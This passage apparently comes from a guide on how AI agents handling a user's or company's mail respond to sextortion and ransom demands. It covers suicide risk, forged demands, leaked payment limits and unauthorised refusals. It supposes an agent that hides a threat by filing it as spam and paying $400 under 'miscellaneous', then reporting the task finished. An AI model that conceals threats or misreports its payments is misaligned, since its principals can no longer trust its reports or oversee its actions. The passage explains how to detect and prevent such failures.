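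Victims may also be in danger from their own despair. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* reports that dozens of young people have died by suicide after sextortion. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had received more than 40,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors by August 2026, compared with 50,000 in all of 2025. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 15% of victims said they had physically hurt themselves in response. If the user wakes up and writes that they cannot live with this, the agent should stop discussing the $400 and help them reach emergency services or someone they trust.

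### How the response goes wrong

A principal can detect most failures from the agent's records if the records show when each message arrived, what the agent checked, who made the decision and what the agent sent.

When an agent pays a forged demand, usually nobody has checked the demand first. The principal may spot the forgery immediately, as the user would if the photographs showed somebody else, but by then the money is gone and the sender knows that demands sent to this mailbox get paid.

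Leaks of a payment limit are harder to spot. Suppose the agent tells the gang that it cannot approve more than $50,000, and the gang drops its demand from $200,000 to $50,000. The company may think its agent has bargained well, when the gang might have accepted $30,000. A series of settlements at or just below the limit is a strong sign of a leak, as is a demand that matches the company's insurance cover. The surest remedy is to keep the limit and the amount of cover from the part of the agent that writes to outsiders. That part can pass each offer to a person or a separate program that answers only yes or no.

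If the agent refuses without authority, it will have sent a refusal with no recorded decision behind it, and the principal may first hear about the threat when the harm occurs. The agent should also check its wording, because "we will not be paying" is a refusal even if the agent only meant to gain time.

An agent may also hide a threat because the threat gets in the way of its task. If the user has asked for an empty inbox by morning, the agent might file the stranger's message as spam and report that it has finished. It might also pay the $400 and list the payment under "miscellaneous". The user can catch this by comparing the mail server's log with the agent's report, and the bank statement with the payments the agent has explained. A designer can make such concealment less likely by counting a reported threat as a success even when the task is left undone.

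A company that announces it never pays and then pays in secret gives up the chance to bargain openly, and the gang it paid knows the announcement was false. Signs of a secret payment are a ransom in the accounts, often recorded under the name of a consultant or recovery service, and later demands that mention it. If the directors think they might make an exception, they should announce something narrower, such as that their agent has no power to pay extortionists. That would still be true if they later paid a ransom through the company's bank.
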